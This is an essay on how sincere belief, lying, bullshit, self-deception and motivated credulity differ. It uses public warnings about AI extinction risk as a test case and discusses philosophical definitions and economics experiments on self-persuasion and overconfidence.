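# Between sincere belief and lying: self-deception, bullshit and motivated credulity, with AI risk warnings as the test case

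## Why "sincere or lying" leaves cases out

Philosophers, psychologists and economists have described several conditions that fit neither sincere belief nor lying well, though these are the two explanations that first come to mind when somebody makes an alarming claim in public. People deceive themselves, or argue for a position because their job requires it and end up believing it. Some talk without caring whether what they say is true, and many accept a claim they like when they would have checked one they disliked. Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) make a good test case because arguments over them so often turn into arguments over whether the people giving the warnings believe them.

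Take the claim "AI has a ten per cent chance of wiping out humanity", and suppose that five people make it in the same words:

- The informed speaker has studied the evidence, and it supports a figure near ten per cent. Her belief is warranted, whatever else she may want.
- The liar thinks the danger negligible. He gives the figure because it brings in donations.
- The self-deceived speaker has built a career on the danger. He has talked himself into the figure by dwelling on whatever supports it and finding excuses to set the rest aside.
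- The bullshitter, in the sense that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word, wants to sound grave and well informed. Ten per cent has the right ring, and she has never wondered whether it is true.
- The credulous speaker heard the figure from someone he likes. It fitted what he already thought of technology companies, so he passed it on without checking. His state is motivated credulity.

Sorting these five speakers into believers and liars works poorly. The liar is easy to place, but the informed, the self-deceived and the credulous speaker would all sincerely assert the figure, so they all count as believers even though only the informed speaker has good grounds for it. The bullshitter fits neither group.

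### What counts as a lie

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the four-condition definition that most philosophers start from. A person lies when they make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it. Silence is not a lie, because a silent person normally states nothing. A misleading statement that the speaker knows is true is not a lie either. In a stock example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter. A speaker on AI risk palters if they say, correctly, that some experts put the risk at ten per cent, while privately thinking those experts are fools.

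Definitions of lying differ on how firmly the speaker must disbelieve the statement. The philosopher Thomas Carson holds that it is enough not to believe it, or to think it probably false. Seana Shiffrin's definition is about as broad, and counts people as lying if they assert a statement without qualification when they have no view on whether it is true. The bullshitter among the five speakers, who states the ten per cent figure flatly with no opinion either way, is therefore lying on Shiffrin's definition but not on the four-condition definition, which requires her to believe the figure is false.

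The larger dispute is over whether lying requires an intention to deceive. In the second *Godfather* film, a witness named Pentangeli, who has already declared in writing that he knew the mafia boss Corleone, tells a US Senate committee that he never knew any godfather. Everyone present knows that this is false, and he knows that they know. He seems to lie without hoping to fool anybody. The philosopher Andreas Stokke concludes that lying doesn't require intent to deceive. According to a review of his book *Lying and Insincerity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds instead that the liar proposes to make the statement common ground, meaning something that the parties accept for the purposes of the exchange, whether or not they believe it. Pentangeli wants the committee to accept officially what nobody on it believes. Marsili's (2017) doctoral thesis also drops the intent condition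 and defines lying as insincere assertion.

Others doubt that such bald-faced lies are free of deceit. Stokke's reviewer points out that Pentangeli's denial may make people wonder whether his earlier statement was sincere, and *Don't be deceived* defends the view that bald-faced lies are deceitful assertions. The dispute matters little for warnings about AI, since a person who warns an audience normally wants to be believed. It would matter for a spokesman who recites an official line that everyone in the room knows nobody believes.

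### Whether a self-deceived speaker is sincere

Sincerity looks simpler. On a conception that Eriksson (2011) describes as widely endorsed, people speak sincerely when their words express a state of mind they have. For a plain assertion that state is belief, so a speaker who asserts something without believing it is insincere.

Self-deception is a problem for this rule. *How to Express Implicit Attitudes* (Unnsteinsson 2023) gives the example of a bald man who believes, deep down, that he is bald, but would not say so to others or even to himself. If he announces that he has plenty of hair, he is insincere under the simple rule because he does not believe it. Yet he is not knowingly hiding anything, and being called insincere would baffle him.

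Chan and Kahane (2011), in *The Trouble with Being Sincere*, argue that persuasive counterexamples defeat the simple rule, and then consider four replacements. Under these, respectively, a speaker is insincere if he (a) does not express a belief in what he says, (b) does not believe that he believes it, (c) does not assent to it, or (d) expresses none of these states. The choice matters for the bald man, who is insincere under (a) because he has no such belief to express, but not under (b) or (c), because he believes that he believes what he says and assents to it. Chan and Kahane find counterexamples to all four, so anyone who calls a self-deceived person "sincere" or "insincere" as though the word had a settled meaning is claiming too much.

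On the view Stokke calls shallow insincerity, a speaker is insincere if he consciously believes the opposite of what he says, even if his unconscious beliefs lean the other way. Stokke judges sincerity by conscious motives and explicit beliefs, which he takes to be what a speaker can answer for. By that standard the bald man is sincere, and so is the speaker who has talked himself into believing the ten per cent figure.

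Unnsteinsson defends the opposing view, that a belief the speaker would never admit to can settle whether the speaker is sincere. In his main case, a man firmly believes that a friend should get a golden bathtub for her birthday, but would be ashamed to hold such an opinion. He says "A golden bathtub would be nice" and takes himself to be floating an idea. If his assistant, whose job is to buy the present, comes back with a gold chaise longue, she has got it wrong, because the hidden belief was what he meant. The argument needs words that fit both the hidden attitude and the avowed one, and Unnsteinsson says that it would not work for someone who believes the opposite of what he asserts. So it applies to a person who says "AI could be very dangerous", thinks of himself as merely raising a possibility, and is in fact convinced. It does not apply to someone who flatly claims ten per cent but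 doubts it underneath.

By Stokke's standard, an assertion is sincere when speakers say what they take themselves to believe. This standard is the more workable for public speech, because listeners can at least ask speakers what they take themselves to believe. But it makes calling someone sincere weak praise. The everyday word means more than this. *On sincerity*, an online essay, connects sincerity with something like truth-seeking and counts self-deception among the failures close to it.

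The Victorian mathematician and philosopher William Clifford made the same point with the story of a shipowner. As the University of Notre Dame's *Can Beliefs Be Unethical?* retells it, the owner convinced himself that his ship was safe and sent it on a long voyage without inspection or repairs, causing the passengers' deaths. Clifford grants that the owner's belief was sincere but condemns him anyway, because he "had no right to believe" on the evidence before him and had reached the belief by stifling his doubts.

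### Three questions instead of one

Clifford's verdict needs a second question beside "does he believe it?", and Frankfurt's bullshitter needs one more. What does the speaker believe? How did the belief arise? Does the speaker care whether the claim is true? The five speakers answer differently:

| Speaker | What does the speaker believe? | How did the belief arise? | Does the speaker care whether the claim is true? |
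|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | The figure is about right | From evidence that supports it | Yes |
| Liar | The figure is wrong | By any route, good or bad | Yes, if only to steer round the truth |
| Self-deceived | He takes himself to believe the figure, perhaps with doubts underneath | A motive biased his handling of the evidence | He thinks so |
| Bullshitter | Possibly nothing definite | The claim needs no belief behind it | No |
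| Credulous | The figure is about right | It suited him, and he did not check | Yes, but not enough to check |

The bullshitter and the credulous speaker are easy to confuse, since neither has looked into the matter. When somebody proves the figure wrong, the credulous speaker loses a belief and may well be embarrassed, whereas the bullshitter loses only something to say.

Asking only whether a speaker believes a claim today also misses how the belief arose. In self-persuasion, a speaker's private belief shifts towards the position they have to argue. In blowback, an organisation or elite comes to believe the message it designed to persuade others.

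People are unreliable judges of whether they care about truth. *Self-Deception about Truthfulness* explores the possibility that we deceive ourselves about how truthful we are in forming and revising our beliefs, and that political life makes this especially likely. This is why the table includes the phrase "he thinks so".

The states also combine. Kotzee (2019), in *Bullshit Assertion*, imagines a visitor to an art gallery who repeats the old line about Eskimos having a hundred words for snow. The visitor knows the line is false, so it is a lie, but says it to look cultured and does not care whether the hosts believe it. Kotzee also notes that people come to believe their own bullshit, which is awkward for a theory that defines bullshit by indifference to truth. He reports the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that entirely honest people repeat on trust what others made up. One person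 can therefore pass through several of these states. A campaigner might pick up the ten per cent figure because it suited her, use it in speeches for its effect, become convinced of it through repetition, and then check the evidence and find that it does or does not support the figure.

### Any of the five may be right

A speaker's state of mind does not settle whether a claim is true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, guards demand that the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tell them where his comrade Ramon Gris is. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, so he tells them Gris is in the cemetery, and the guards find him there. On the four-condition definition, Ibbieta lied even though what he said was true. Stokke gives an example closer to public warnings, in which a politician tells the public that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction although he believes intelligence reports that it has none.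 The reports turn out to be wrong, and Stokke judges that the politician lied. Some philosophers hold that a lie must also be false, but even they would not infer from a speaker's disbelief that the statement is false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* includes a false belief in its minimal definition of self-deception. A definition based only on how a motive biased the handling of the evidence better suits disputed risks, where nobody yet knows who is right. If Clifford's ship had come home safely, the owner's belief in its safety would have been true but just as badly founded.

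Humanity will either survive AI or not, and neither outcome would show that ten per cent was the correct probability beforehand. The figure is right if the best available evidence supports a number of about that size, and that doesn't depend on which of the five speakers gives it.

The speaker's state of mind affects how much her word is worth. An informed speaker who says "ten per cent" gives a listener some reason to believe it, but a bullshitter gives none, since she would have said it anyway. If a liar is well placed to judge, such as an engineer who has worked on the systems for years, her private opinion is some evidence against the claim. The same applies to reassurance. "AI has no chance of wiping out humanity" can come from someone who has weighed the evidence, from an executive who knows better, from an investor who has talked himself into it, or from a commentator who likes how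 calm it sounds.

### Paying people to report what they believe

Asking speakers what they privately think will not catch liars, because they can lie to the interviewer too. Economists partly solve this by asking for a probability and paying by a rule that rewards reporting one's real belief. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, used such a rule with 473 competitors at four international debating tournaments to find out whether arguing a side changes what debaters privately think. For example, debaters had to judge whether more than 35 per cent of UK citizens interviewed for a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.

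Each report earned a lottery ticket for a fixed prize, and the chance of winning was

1 − (R − r)²

where r is the reported probability, from 0 to 1, and R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is not. The further the report lies from the truth, the worse the ticket, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance.

Suppose a debater believes a statement is 60 per cent likely to be true. If she reports 0.6, her chance of winning is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 if the statement is true and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 if it is false, so her overall chance is 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76. If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, those chances become 0.99 and 0.19, and her overall chance falls to 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.19 = 0.67. For any belief p and report r, her overall chance is 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)². She controls only the last term, so she does best by reporting r = p, which makes it zero.

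In theory, paying with chances at a prize, rather than cash in proportion to the score, removes the temptation for cautious people to hedge towards the middle. Schwardmann and colleagues note that economists still debate whether the rule brings out true beliefs in practice. The formula itself gives one reason for caution, because small exaggerations cost almost nothing. With the 30-euro prize that Schwardmann and colleagues offered at their offline tournaments, someone who believes 0.6 and reports 0.9 loses 2.70 euros on average, and only if that report is the one drawn for payment. A person who privately puts a risk at 2 per cent and reports 10 per cent gives up less than one percentage point of the chance to win, or about 19 cents. Someone who enjoys sounding alarmed, or who wants to support a cause, might accept that loss.

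The rule also works only for statements whose truth the organisers can check. Nobody could pay out after human extinction, so paid measurement can measure beliefs about AI only through nearer-term claims that can be checked. Even then, it measures only what the speaker believes. Self-deceived and credulous speakers would bet on their figure, just as an informed speaker would.

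## How people deceive themselves, and why it may help them persuade

Self-deceived speakers will bet on their figure because they think they believe it, and this makes self-deception hard to explain. When one person deceives another, the deceiver knows something that the victim doesn't, so someone who deceives himself seems to need to know it and not know it at the same time.

### One person as deceiver and deceived

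Suppose that the self-deceived speaker with the ten per cent figure has evidence that supports only one per cent. If he deceived himself the way a liar deceives an audience, he would have to believe the one per cent figure as the deceiver and the ten per cent figure as the victim. He would also have to carry out a plan to mislead himself without noticing it, because the plan would fail if he knew about it.

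The American philosopher Donald Davidson accepted that a self-deceiver is in something like this position, and explained it by treating the mind as divided. In his 1985 essay "Deception and Division", a man named Carlos has to take a driving test that he has failed twice. His instructor has discouraged him, but he knows the examiner's assistant and trusts in his own charm. Carlos sees that the evidence as a whole suggests he will fail again. The thought is painful, so he pushes it aside and dwells on the assistant and his charm until he believes he will pass. His belief that he will probably fail therefore helps cause his belief that he will pass.

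Davidson held that people can keep conflicting beliefs as long as they never put them together. Carlos accepts, in general, that one should believe whatever all of one's evidence supports. A boundary in his mind keeps him from applying that rule to his belief about the test, which he would otherwise have to give up. Davidson offered the boundary as a way to describe irrational thinking coherently, and did not think anyone could find it by looking inward. A critic can therefore fairly complain that the irrationality is the only evidence for the boundary.

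Alfred Mele, another American philosopher, argued that ordinary self-deception needs neither the two beliefs nor the plan. He set out four conditions which are together enough for a person to have deceived himself into believing a claim:

1. The belief is false.
2. The person handles evidence that bears on the claim, or seems to, in a way that a motive has biased.
3. The biased handling causes the belief, and does so in the normal way rather than by a fluke.
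4. The evidence the person has at the time supports the opposite of the claim better than it supports the claim.

The four conditions do not include an intention to deceive or a hidden true belief. For disputed risks, one has to apply only the last three.

Mele described several ways a motive can bias how people handle evidence, and all of them could affect the speaker with the ten per cent figure. He reads a survey in which researchers put the risk far below his own figure, and decides that they haven't thought about it. An engineer declines to discuss the subject with him, and he takes her silence for fear. He often rereads the papers that alarmed him but seldom the replies. When he looks for new evidence, he asks people who are likely to support his view. Mele's example of such a search is Betty, a campaign worker who admires her candidate and hopes that the rumours of his sexism are false.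 She looks through his voting record for signs of good conduct and asks colleagues in the campaign office about him, so she can miss strong evidence that she would have found elsewhere.

Each of these steps can feel like honest thinking to the person who takes it. The speaker may never have believed the figure was one per cent, because he never added up the evidence that would have led him there. Mele did not deny that somebody might set out to deceive himself and succeed, but he held that such cases are unusual and that a theory built around them misdescribes the rest.

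The objection to Mele is that his conditions describe bias, and that self-deception is something more. The psychologist Steven Pinker takes this view in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* (2011). He requires two representations of the same matter, one accurate and one distorted, and the part of the mind that has the accurate one must control what reaches the part that has the distorted one. Someone with an inaccurate thermostat may set it higher than the temperature he wants in order to get that temperature, and Pinker thinks it unnecessary to call this self-deception. By this standard Betty is only biased, unless some part of her knows the truth about the candidate.

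Pinker's distinction between handling evidence in a biased way and hiding an accurate belief from oneself is real, but an observer can seldom apply it to a public speaker. Books, interviews and replies to critics sometimes show what a speaker read, didn't read or explained away, but they normally don't show whether he has an accurate belief that he keeps even from himself. For warnings about AI, it is therefore more useful to take "self-deception" to mean biased handling of evidence, which doesn't imply that the speaker secretly knows better.

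### Deceiving oneself into bad news

Carlos and Betty both end up believing what they hoped, but people can also deceive themselves into believing something they would prefer to be false. Philosophers call this "twisted" self-deception, though "unwelcome self-deception" is a plainer name. Mele's standard case is a jealous husband who comes to believe, on thin evidence, that his wife is having an affair, although he badly wants her to be faithful. Hardly anyone hopes that AI will destroy humanity, so wishful thinking can't explain why someone would overrate that danger against his own evidence.

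Mele's explanation draws on the psychologist James Friedrich (1993) and on Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman (1996). On their account, people who test a hypothesis in everyday life are mainly trying to avoid the mistakes that would be worst for them. How bad each mistake would be affects how much evidence they need to accept or reject a claim. For the jealous husband, trusting an unfaithful wife may be the worst error, so a late train and an unfamiliar name on her phone are enough to convince him. A husband who dreaded losing his marriage more than being a fool would need overwhelming evidence to believe in the affair, and might deceive himself into thinking his wife was faithful. The same mechanism therefore produces both welcome and unwelcome beliefs, depending on which error the person fears more.

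Mele also allowed for a simpler cause. Jealousy or fear can make alarming evidence more vivid and easier to recall, without the person weighing which error would be worse. Observers can't easily tell the two explanations apart, since people usually fear the error that would hurt them most.

The account applies to both sides of the debate about AI risk. A researcher who would never forgive herself for ignoring a catastrophe needs little evidence to accept a warning, while an executive whose company would lose billions by pausing for a danger that turned out to be imaginary needs a great deal. Neither has to be lying, and their different thresholds are not evidence of how large the danger is.

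### When acting on a warning pays

Part of this is perfectly rational. Suppose that a person must either act on a warning or ignore it. If she acts and the danger is imaginary, she loses C, the cost of a false alarm. If she ignores the warning and the danger is real, she loses L, the cost of a missed danger. Leave out any loss when she chooses correctly, and let p be the probability that the danger is real. Acting then costs her (1 − p)C on average, and ignoring costs her pL. Acting is better when

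pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(C + L).

If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed danger costs 99, the threshold is 1/100, or one per cent. The choice at several probabilities looks like this:

| Probability that the danger is real | Average loss from acting | Average loss from ignoring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.995 | 0.495 | Ignore |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | Either |
| 2% | 0.98 | 1.98 | Act |
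| 50% | 0.50 | 49.50 | Act |

A person who thinks the danger has a two per cent chance of being real should therefore act, but the calculation gives her no reason to think the danger likely. L and C affect whether she should act, while p depends only on the evidence. She can reason that the danger would be terrible and must therefore be taken seriously, but it doesn't follow that the danger is probably real.

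Pinker illustrates the general point with a thermometer. Someone who keeps dressing too warmly should change his rule about when to put on a sweater. If he instead adjusts the thermometer to read five degrees high, he will dress correctly, but he will also leave his potted plants outside to die on a freezing night. An inflated belief causes the same problem because it affects other decisions too. Suppose a drastic precaution against the same danger wastes 33 units if the danger is imaginary, while going without it loses 99 if the danger is real. The precaution is worth taking only if the probability of danger is above 33/(33 + 99), or 25 per cent. At an honest estimate of two per cent, taking it loses 32.34 units on average and going without it loses 1.98. The person who has talked herself up to 50 per cent will take it anyway, although her evidence doesn't support doing so.

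In Pinker's own example, which concerns optimism, a venture has a 35 per cent chance of success and is worth trying. A mind that tries only what it thinks has better than even odds has to delude itself into seeing a 70 per cent chance. A mind that tries anything above 30 per cent can go ahead without changing its estimate. Pinker sees no reason why evolution should have preferred the deluded mind. His argument concerns what a well-designed mind would do, so it doesn't show that real people keep their beliefs separate from their decision rules. The error-cost account suggests that they often don't, because the fear of missing a danger lowers the evidence they need to believe in it as well as to act on it.

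The formula doesn't settle how much precaution AI deserves either. The values 1 and 99 are only illustrative. People who want to slow AI development and people who want to speed it up disagree about both p and C, which would include any medical or economic benefits lost to delay. If L is the end of humanity, one can set it so high that the threshold falls almost to zero, and following the rule then means acting on nearly any story of doom, however poorly supported. The rule is useful when there is some evidence for p, C and L.

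### How a frightening belief can pay

The harm from a false belief often falls on different people, or at a different time, from the rewards of holding it. Whether one campaigner puts the risk from AI at one per cent or fifty makes almost no difference to whether humanity survives, but it can make a large difference this month to whether her friends think her serious, whether a foundation offers her a job and whether journalists return her calls. She can hate the content of the belief and still like what may come with it, such as a cause, clever company and the sense of having seen what others missed.

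Besides fear of a serious mistake, another possible motive for unwelcome self-deception is the wish to remain someone who sees the danger. A person who warns about AI may hope the danger isn't real, but that wish can still bias her handling of the evidence in all the ways Mele described. The rewards for a belief depend on the company a person keeps. In a firm that sells AI products, or among investors who have bet on AI, the reassuring belief brings friends and promotion, and a colleague who keeps mentioning extinction may be excluded socially.

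Rewards of this kind explain how someone could come to believe something without good evidence. They don't show that any particular person did, because a person with excellent evidence for a warning gains the same friends and job.

### Trivers's theory

The rewards described so far come from being seen to hold a belief that others like. The American evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed a more direct benefit, that believing a falsehood makes a person better at persuading others of it. He stated the idea in one sentence of his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Pinker suggests that this sentence may have the highest ratio of profundity to words in the history of the social sciences.

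Animals, including people, often gain by deceiving each other. Those they deceive lose by it, so natural selection favours any ability to spot deceivers. Deceivers then do better if they give fewer signs of what they are doing, and on this argument an animal unaware of its own deception gives none. The psychologist Robert Kurzban, reviewing Trivers's later book *The Folly of Fools*, calls the mechanism "belief copying" and gives the example of two animals fighting over food (Kurzban 2012). If one wrongly believes it is the stronger, it acts accordingly, and the other may adopt the belief and back away.

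Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel later worked out the theory at length. According to von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, people who believe their own falsehoods gain in three ways when they deceive others:

- They avoid the signs that go with conscious lying.
- They are spared the mental effort of lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth as well as the story, while a person who believes the story has only the story to remember.
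- They may suffer milder punishment if others find them out. Donors who learn that a charity's director invented a frightening forecast will treat her as a fraud. If she believed the forecast, they may think her a fool and leave it at that.

Von Hippel and Trivers add that people who think too well of themselves can show more confidence than is justified, which brings many social advantages.

This answers the question of why anyone would have a mind that misleads itself. Pinker, who criticizes loose uses of the idea, agrees that the audience resolves the paradox, because the distorted belief is there for other people to see while the accurate one keeps the person from losing touch with reality altogether. Von Hippel and Trivers explain how one person can hold both beliefs by pointing to divisions that psychologists already study, between conscious and unconscious memories, conscious and unconscious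 attitudes, and automatic and controlled thinking. Their self-deceiver is therefore closer to Davidson's Carlos than to Mele's Betty. In Trivers's own definition, as Kurzban quotes it, the mind preferentially keeps true information out of consciousness and holds it, "if held at all", in varying degrees of unconsciousness. That qualification means the definition also covers people who never registered the truth, and Kurzban thinks Trivers includes too much.

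If the accurate belief survives somewhere in the self-deceiver's mind, it may show. *Protesting too much*, a commentary on von Hippel and Trivers, takes its title from *Hamlet*, in which a lady vows fidelity to her husband so passionately that she arouses suspicion. She may be a hypocrite who knows what she feels, or she may be trying to convince herself. The second possibility is awkward for Trivers's theory, because a self-deceiver whose insistence gives her away loses the advantage that self-deception was supposed to bring.

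Someone whose warning rests on good evidence has these advantages too. She shows no signs of lying, has only one story to keep in mind, and can plead an honest mistake if she turns out to be wrong.

### Paying people to impress an interviewer

Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele, two of the economists behind the debating experiment, published a test of the theory in 2019. They gave 288 people in a Munich laboratory ten minutes to solve up to 15 pattern puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. A computer then ranked the subjects within anonymous groups of four. Half of the subjects, the contestants, next learned that they could earn 15 euros by convincing "employers" in short face-to-face meetings later that they had done well. The other half did not know about the meetings.

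At this point every subject privately stated the probability that he or she had one of the top two scores in the group. Schwardmann and van der Weele rewarded honest answers using a different rule from the squared penalty they used for the debaters. Each subject named the chance of winning at which a lottery ticket would be as attractive as a bet on their own score, with the same three-euro prize for either. The computer then drew a probability at random. If it was higher than the stated figure, the subject got a ticket with that chance of winning, and otherwise the bet. Someone who believes 60 per cent but says 80 can therefore end up with the worse option. If the computer draws 70, she gets a bet that she thinks has a 60 per cent chance instead of a ticket with a 70 per cent chance.

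Contestants put their chance of being in the top two of four at 62.0 per cent on average, and the control group put theirs at 57.8 per cent. The average should have been 50, so the controls were already about eight points too confident, and the prospect of persuading somebody added another four. The difference between the groups was barely significant (P = 0.049, against the usual limit of 0.05), and it loses significance without one control subject, who had put his or her chance at five per cent. Schwardmann and van der Weele reply that this subject was in fact outside the top two, and that Trivers would expect people with something to gain to lack such realism. That is a fair reason for keeping the subject in the data, but a result that depends on one person is still weak.

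They therefore ran the first stage again with 400 new subjects. Contestants averaged 60.8 per cent and controls 54.4, a gap of 6.4 points (P = 0.006). This second result is stronger evidence for the effect than the first.

Whether it amounts to self-deception depends on how far one trusts the payment rule to make subjects answer honestly. If the computer is equally likely to draw any probability, overstating one's belief by 4.2 points costs only about a quarter of a cent on average, with a three-euro prize, which is too little to stop subjects from exaggerating slightly. The better argument for self-deception is that they had little reason to exaggerate, since the instructions stressed that nobody else in the experiment would see their answers. A subject might still have wanted to look consistent to the experimenter, or to feel less guilty about boasting later. Schwardmann and van der Weele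 looked for both motives in the follow-up and found no evidence of either, but they did find some suggestive evidence that subjects were motivated by a wish to persuade.

The second stage tested whether confidence helps people persuade. Confident people may differ from others in charm or looks, so Schwardmann and van der Weele needed a way to change confidence at random. They showed each contestant a coloured ball, which the computer drew from an urn with 15 black balls and 5 red ones if the contestant was in the top two, and from an urn with 15 red and 5 black otherwise. A black ball was therefore good news, but a quarter of the time the colour was misleading. These errors made some people more confident and others less, regardless of their ability or personality.

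The contestants then met the employers. Each contestant said one sentence, stating the percentage chance that he or she was in the top two, and the employer had a few seconds to study the contestant's face and posture. Employers earned more if they judged correctly. For every extra percentage point of private confidence, the employers' estimate of the contestant's chance rose by 0.32 points, though this figure is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). Much of the effect remained after Schwardmann and van der Weele controlled for the stated number, so something in the contestants' manner mattered as well.

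Multiplying the two results suggests that the extra 4.2 points of confidence raised an employer's estimate of a contestant by about 1.3 points, if confidence that comes from wanting to persuade has the same effect as confidence that comes from a black ball. A gain that small would rarely decide a single conversation, but it could matter over a lifetime of meetings, and even more over evolutionary time.

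In a third of the sessions, the employers first spent three minutes on a tutorial about signs of lying, such as fidgeting and fast breathing. Schwardmann and van der Weele expected confidence to matter more in these sessions, because trained employers should be better at spotting people who are bluffing. But private confidence had no detectable effect on trained employers, though they still managed to identify the better performers. By chance, very few contestants in these sessions saw a ball of the wrong colour, so there was little random variation in confidence to study. Schwardmann and van der Weele report the result for the sake of disclosure but do not rely on it. The experiment therefore doesn't support the central step of Trivers's argument, that self-deception helps people get past a good lie detector.

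### Choosing which answers to check

The Munich experiment measured how much people's beliefs changed, but not how they changed them. In *Strategically delusional* (2019), Soldà, Ke and other economists, working with von Hippel, gave 600 online workers a 30-question general knowledge quiz. Half first had to estimate their score as accurately as they could. The other half first wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, then estimated their score. Some subjects in each half could choose their own evidence by picking ten of their answers and seeing whether they were right.

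Participants as a whole guessed slightly below their real scores. Those who had to persuade first put their scores 0.82 of a question higher than the others did, after allowing for their real scores. They also believed they had beaten 73 per cent of the other participants, against 70 per cent among those who had to be accurate first. The clearest difference was in which answers they chose to check. Of the answers chosen by those who would have to persuade, 80 per cent turned out to be correct, compared with 67 per cent for those who had to be accurate.

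That looks like Betty's search for evidence, but in the online experiment the choices of subjects who had to be accurate departed further from their real scores than the choices of subjects who had to persuade. The accuracy group made a point of checking doubtful answers, and so saw results about 12 points worse than its overall performance. A laboratory repeat with 100 students came closer to the theory. The persuaders saw results about 12 points better than their real performance, and the accuracy group saw results about 5 points worse. Subjects who had to be accurate looked for their mistakes both times, which may be more useful to someone who wants to avoid self-deception than anything found about the persuaders.

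Soldà and colleagues had expected the gap in confidence to widen when people could choose their own feedback, but found no clear sign that it did. In the laboratory, the persuaders gave higher estimates of their own scores, but the difference was significant only after adjusting for how many questions they had answered correctly. In the working paper, the researchers claim that the extra confidence made people more persuasive, but in the abstract of the version published in *Experimental Economics* they claim only "suggestive evidence" for this.

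The order of tasks also makes the estimates harder to interpret. The persuaders stated their beliefs after writing a one-page essay praising themselves, and writing it may have changed their minds. People can persuade themselves by arguing, without any hidden plan to look sincere. The persuaders chose which answers to check before they wrote the essay, so that choice is cleaner evidence for Trivers's theory.

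### Objections to the theory

People are bad at spotting lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the results of more than 200 documents in 2006 and found that people without special training correctly told lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. If ordinary liars go undetected so often, there has been little selection pressure for self-deception to evolve as a way of hiding lies.

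Schwardmann and van der Weele answer that laboratory studies may understate people's skill at detecting lies, since in daily life we try to deceive spouses, recruiters and loan officers, who have much better chances of catching us. This is reasonable for families and workplaces but less convincing for public speech, where most of the audience has never met the speaker and sees her for two minutes on a screen.

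In *Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025), people recorded true and false video messages about news events. The speakers expected their true messages to be more believable than their false ones, but viewers did not find them so. Most of those whose task was to persuade told the truth even when lying would have earned them more. Believing her own lie would therefore have given a liar little advantage here, and self-deception could have evolved as an aid to persuasion only if it really helped. But people evidently think that sincerity persuades, and this expectation may be enough to make a nervous campaigner want to believe what she is about to say in an interview.

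Listeners can also check what they are told. If an employer can look up a contestant's test score, looking confident doesn't help, and overconfidence becomes a liability. Schwardmann and van der Weele conclude that self-deception should be most common where ability is hard to measure and success depends on persuasion. Public forecasts of human extinction would fit that description well, since nobody can check them at the time. A claim that a particular AI system can already do a specific task fits it poorly, because someone can usually test it.

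People may also exaggerate their confidence in public on purpose. In *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* (2021), the management researcher Alex Van Zant reports four experiments and a survey of professional advisers. He compared advisers, who state their judgments to a client, with people who make the same judgments in private. Advisers claimed more certainty than the private group, even after clients had punished them for it. Their private beliefs did not explain the difference. They deliberately raised their stated confidence when others were judging their competence and they stood to gain from looking competent.

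This result is the strongest evidence against explaining every overconfident expert by self-deception. Van Zant's advisers knowingly expressed more confidence than they had. An adviser who privately gives a forecast a 70 per cent chance and tells the client 90 is closer to lying than to self-deception. The findings need not contradict those from Munich, since both effects could occur in the same person. A contestant's private confidence may rise by four points, and he may then add ten more when he speaks.

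Another objection draws on the older explanation of self-deception, that it protects people from threatening thoughts and makes life pleasanter. Pinker accepts that people hold flattering and comforting beliefs, but argues that Trivers's theory doesn't explain them when there is no audience to fool. Kurzban makes a similar complaint about Trivers's account of the 1982 crash of Air Florida Flight 90. The pilot underestimated the danger from ice on the wings, but he had nobody to persuade, and his false belief killed people. Kurzban thinks Trivers gives such harm too little attention in building the theory. A false belief could do less harm if it lasted only while there was an audience, as with a speaker whose alarm fades on the train home, but the experiments described so far did not follow participants after they left.

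The comfort explanation fits Carlos better than an alarmist, because believing in a coming catastrophe doesn't usually calm people down. When people deceive themselves into an unwelcome belief, fear of a harmful mistake and the approval of an audience are both better candidates than comfort, and both could be at work. Experiments would have to vary the two separately to tell which matters more.

### From one's own test score to claims about the world

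The subjects in Munich, and the ones who took the quiz for Soldà and colleagues, were overconfident about themselves. It is pleasant to believe that one is clever, and each person has private information about their own ability. The belief that AI is dangerous is unpleasant, and a speaker's evidence for it consists largely of papers and arguments that anyone can read. A four-point rise in people's opinion of their own puzzle-solving therefore gives little idea of how far, if at all, a wish to persuade could move someone's estimate of an extinction risk.

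Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) ran a closer test in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*. They asked people to persuade others of something, and measured both how they handled information and how persuasive they were. Schwardmann and van der Weele describe the study's topic as an external event, and report that the desire to persuade biased the information people gathered and distorted their beliefs. So the effect does not depend on vanity about one's own ability. It is still an open question whether it extends to an unwelcome claim about a danger that would also threaten the speaker.

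Even where beliefs about the world do shift, the cause may not be the one Trivers proposed, that people convince themselves because this helps them convince others. Yunhao Zhang and David Rand pointed out that researchers had never directly tested this popular explanation. In *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People* (2024), they planned to pay some people to write messages that would persuade readers to support or oppose a social issue, and others only to summarise the arguments on one side. If summarising moved beliefs as much as persuading did, the wish to persuade would not be needed to explain the change, and exposure to one side's arguments might be enough. Zhang and Rand published *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* in *Cognition* in 2025.

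## Coming to believe one's own message

People who argue for a position tend to move towards it. Psychologists have measured this shift since the 1950s, and it is a particular hazard for organisations that test several wordings to see which one persuades.

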